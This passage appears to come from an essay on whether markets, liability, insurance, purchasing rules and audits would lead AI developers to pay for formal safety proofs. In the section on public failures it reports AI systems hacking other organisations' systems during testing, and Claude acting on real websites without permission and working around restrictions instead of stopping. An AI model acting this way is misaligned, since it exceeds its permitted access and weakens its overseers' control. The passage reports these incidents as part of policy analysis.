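In this example, making the developer pay for all the harm isn't enough to make it wait, because it would lose more from the delay than from the accidents the delay would prevent. But most of the revenue it loses in those four weeks goes to rivals, whose customers still get a model, so society loses much less than the developer does. If every company had to wait, each would lose only the sales that customers postponed or gave up, which the last row assumes to be $100 million.

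Proofs about infrastructure avoid most of this cost, because engineers can work on them while others train the next model. Suppose the same developer had a 1% yearly chance of losing $10 billion of its own money if thieves copied its weights. A $20 million proof that prevented 30% of such thefts would save an average of $30 million a year without causing delays, so self-interest alone could justify buying it.

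### Public AI failures and investors

AI companies have recently had several public failures that could have driven away customers or investors. Taylor's *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026) cites disclosures that systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each hacked other organisations' systems during testing. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described further cases in which Claude acted on real websites without permission, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

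Six weeks later, Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares in the largest initial public offering on record. The shares rose 17% on the first day, which valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). They fell below the offer price within a week but were about 45% above it by December 4, Fortune reported.

The offering is only weak evidence that investors don't care about such failures. Anthropic's shares didn't trade publicly until November, so nobody can measure how much the October report changed the company's value. Investors might have paid more without the incidents. A 1% loss on a company worth $1.75 trillion is $17.5 billion, enough to pay for a huge amount of verification, but nobody could distinguish it from price swings as large as those in the first two weeks.

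The incidents were also minor compared with a theft that takes all of a protocol's funds. Anthropic reported them itself, which some investors may have taken as a sign of good management. Customers who wanted a supplier without such problems had few alternatives, since OpenAI and Meta had disclosed failures too. No leading developer offers a model with a proof of safe behaviour, so the episode can't show whether buyers would pay more for one.

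Researchers could learn more from customer spending than from share prices. They could compare how much businesses spent with each AI company before and after a disclosure, as the DeFi studies did with deposits. Meta's shares were already publicly traded when news of its incident appeared, but AI is only part of Meta's business, so a modest reaction would also be hard to detect in its share price.

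### Liability, insurance, purchasing rules and audits

If customers and investors don't reward proof, governments and large buyers could create other reasons to pay for it. Liability law would make developers pay for more of the harm they cause, which raises b in the break-even rule. Liability works best for accidents a company can afford. A company worth $200 billion can't pay for $1 trillion of damage, so its owners bear at most a fifth of the loss. Courts would also need to trace the harm to a particular model, which would be difficult if an attacker had used several.

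Compulsory insurance could help with smaller accidents if insurers charged less for well-verified systems. Insurers would need to know how much a proof lowers the risk, but even in DeFi, with hundreds of recorded thefts, nobody has published a comparison of premiums with and without proof. Rare disasters have almost no loss history, so insurers might refuse to cover them.

Purchasing rules look more promising for infrastructure. A government or bank that buys AI agents could require a proof that the agents can't reach certain data, much as the Paris metro operator required proof from its suppliers. The buyer would have to understand the specification, and governments may lack the staff for that. An Institute for Security and Technology survey of 111 national security experts, reported by Cybersecurity Dive, found that the US government can't verify leading AI companies' claims. The experts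 also worried that the government's dependence on the industry's expertise would give companies too much influence over regulation. A proof that the buyer can recheck reduces that dependence, but only for the properties it covers.

Governments have so far turned to audits, and neither of two recent US measures requires formal proof. Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers of advanced AI, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed in a voluntary White House accord in September 2026 to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

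Attacks on smart contracts are a reason to be careful about relying on audits, since attackers often exploited something the auditors hadn't examined. The choice of auditor matters too. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) warns that safety claims about AI still rest on companies' own tests or on evaluators they select. It proposes an independent body to accredit and fund the evaluators, which would make it harder for companies to pick a lenient one.

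Audit rules could still create some demand for proof if they named specific properties, such as an AI agent's isolation from the systems that monitor it, and accepted a machine-checked proof in place of repeated tests. Aircraft regulators already allow this kind of substitution. Under such rules, a developer would compare the cost of a proof with the cost of the tests it replaced, and the auditor could spend the time saved checking whether the specification was the right one.
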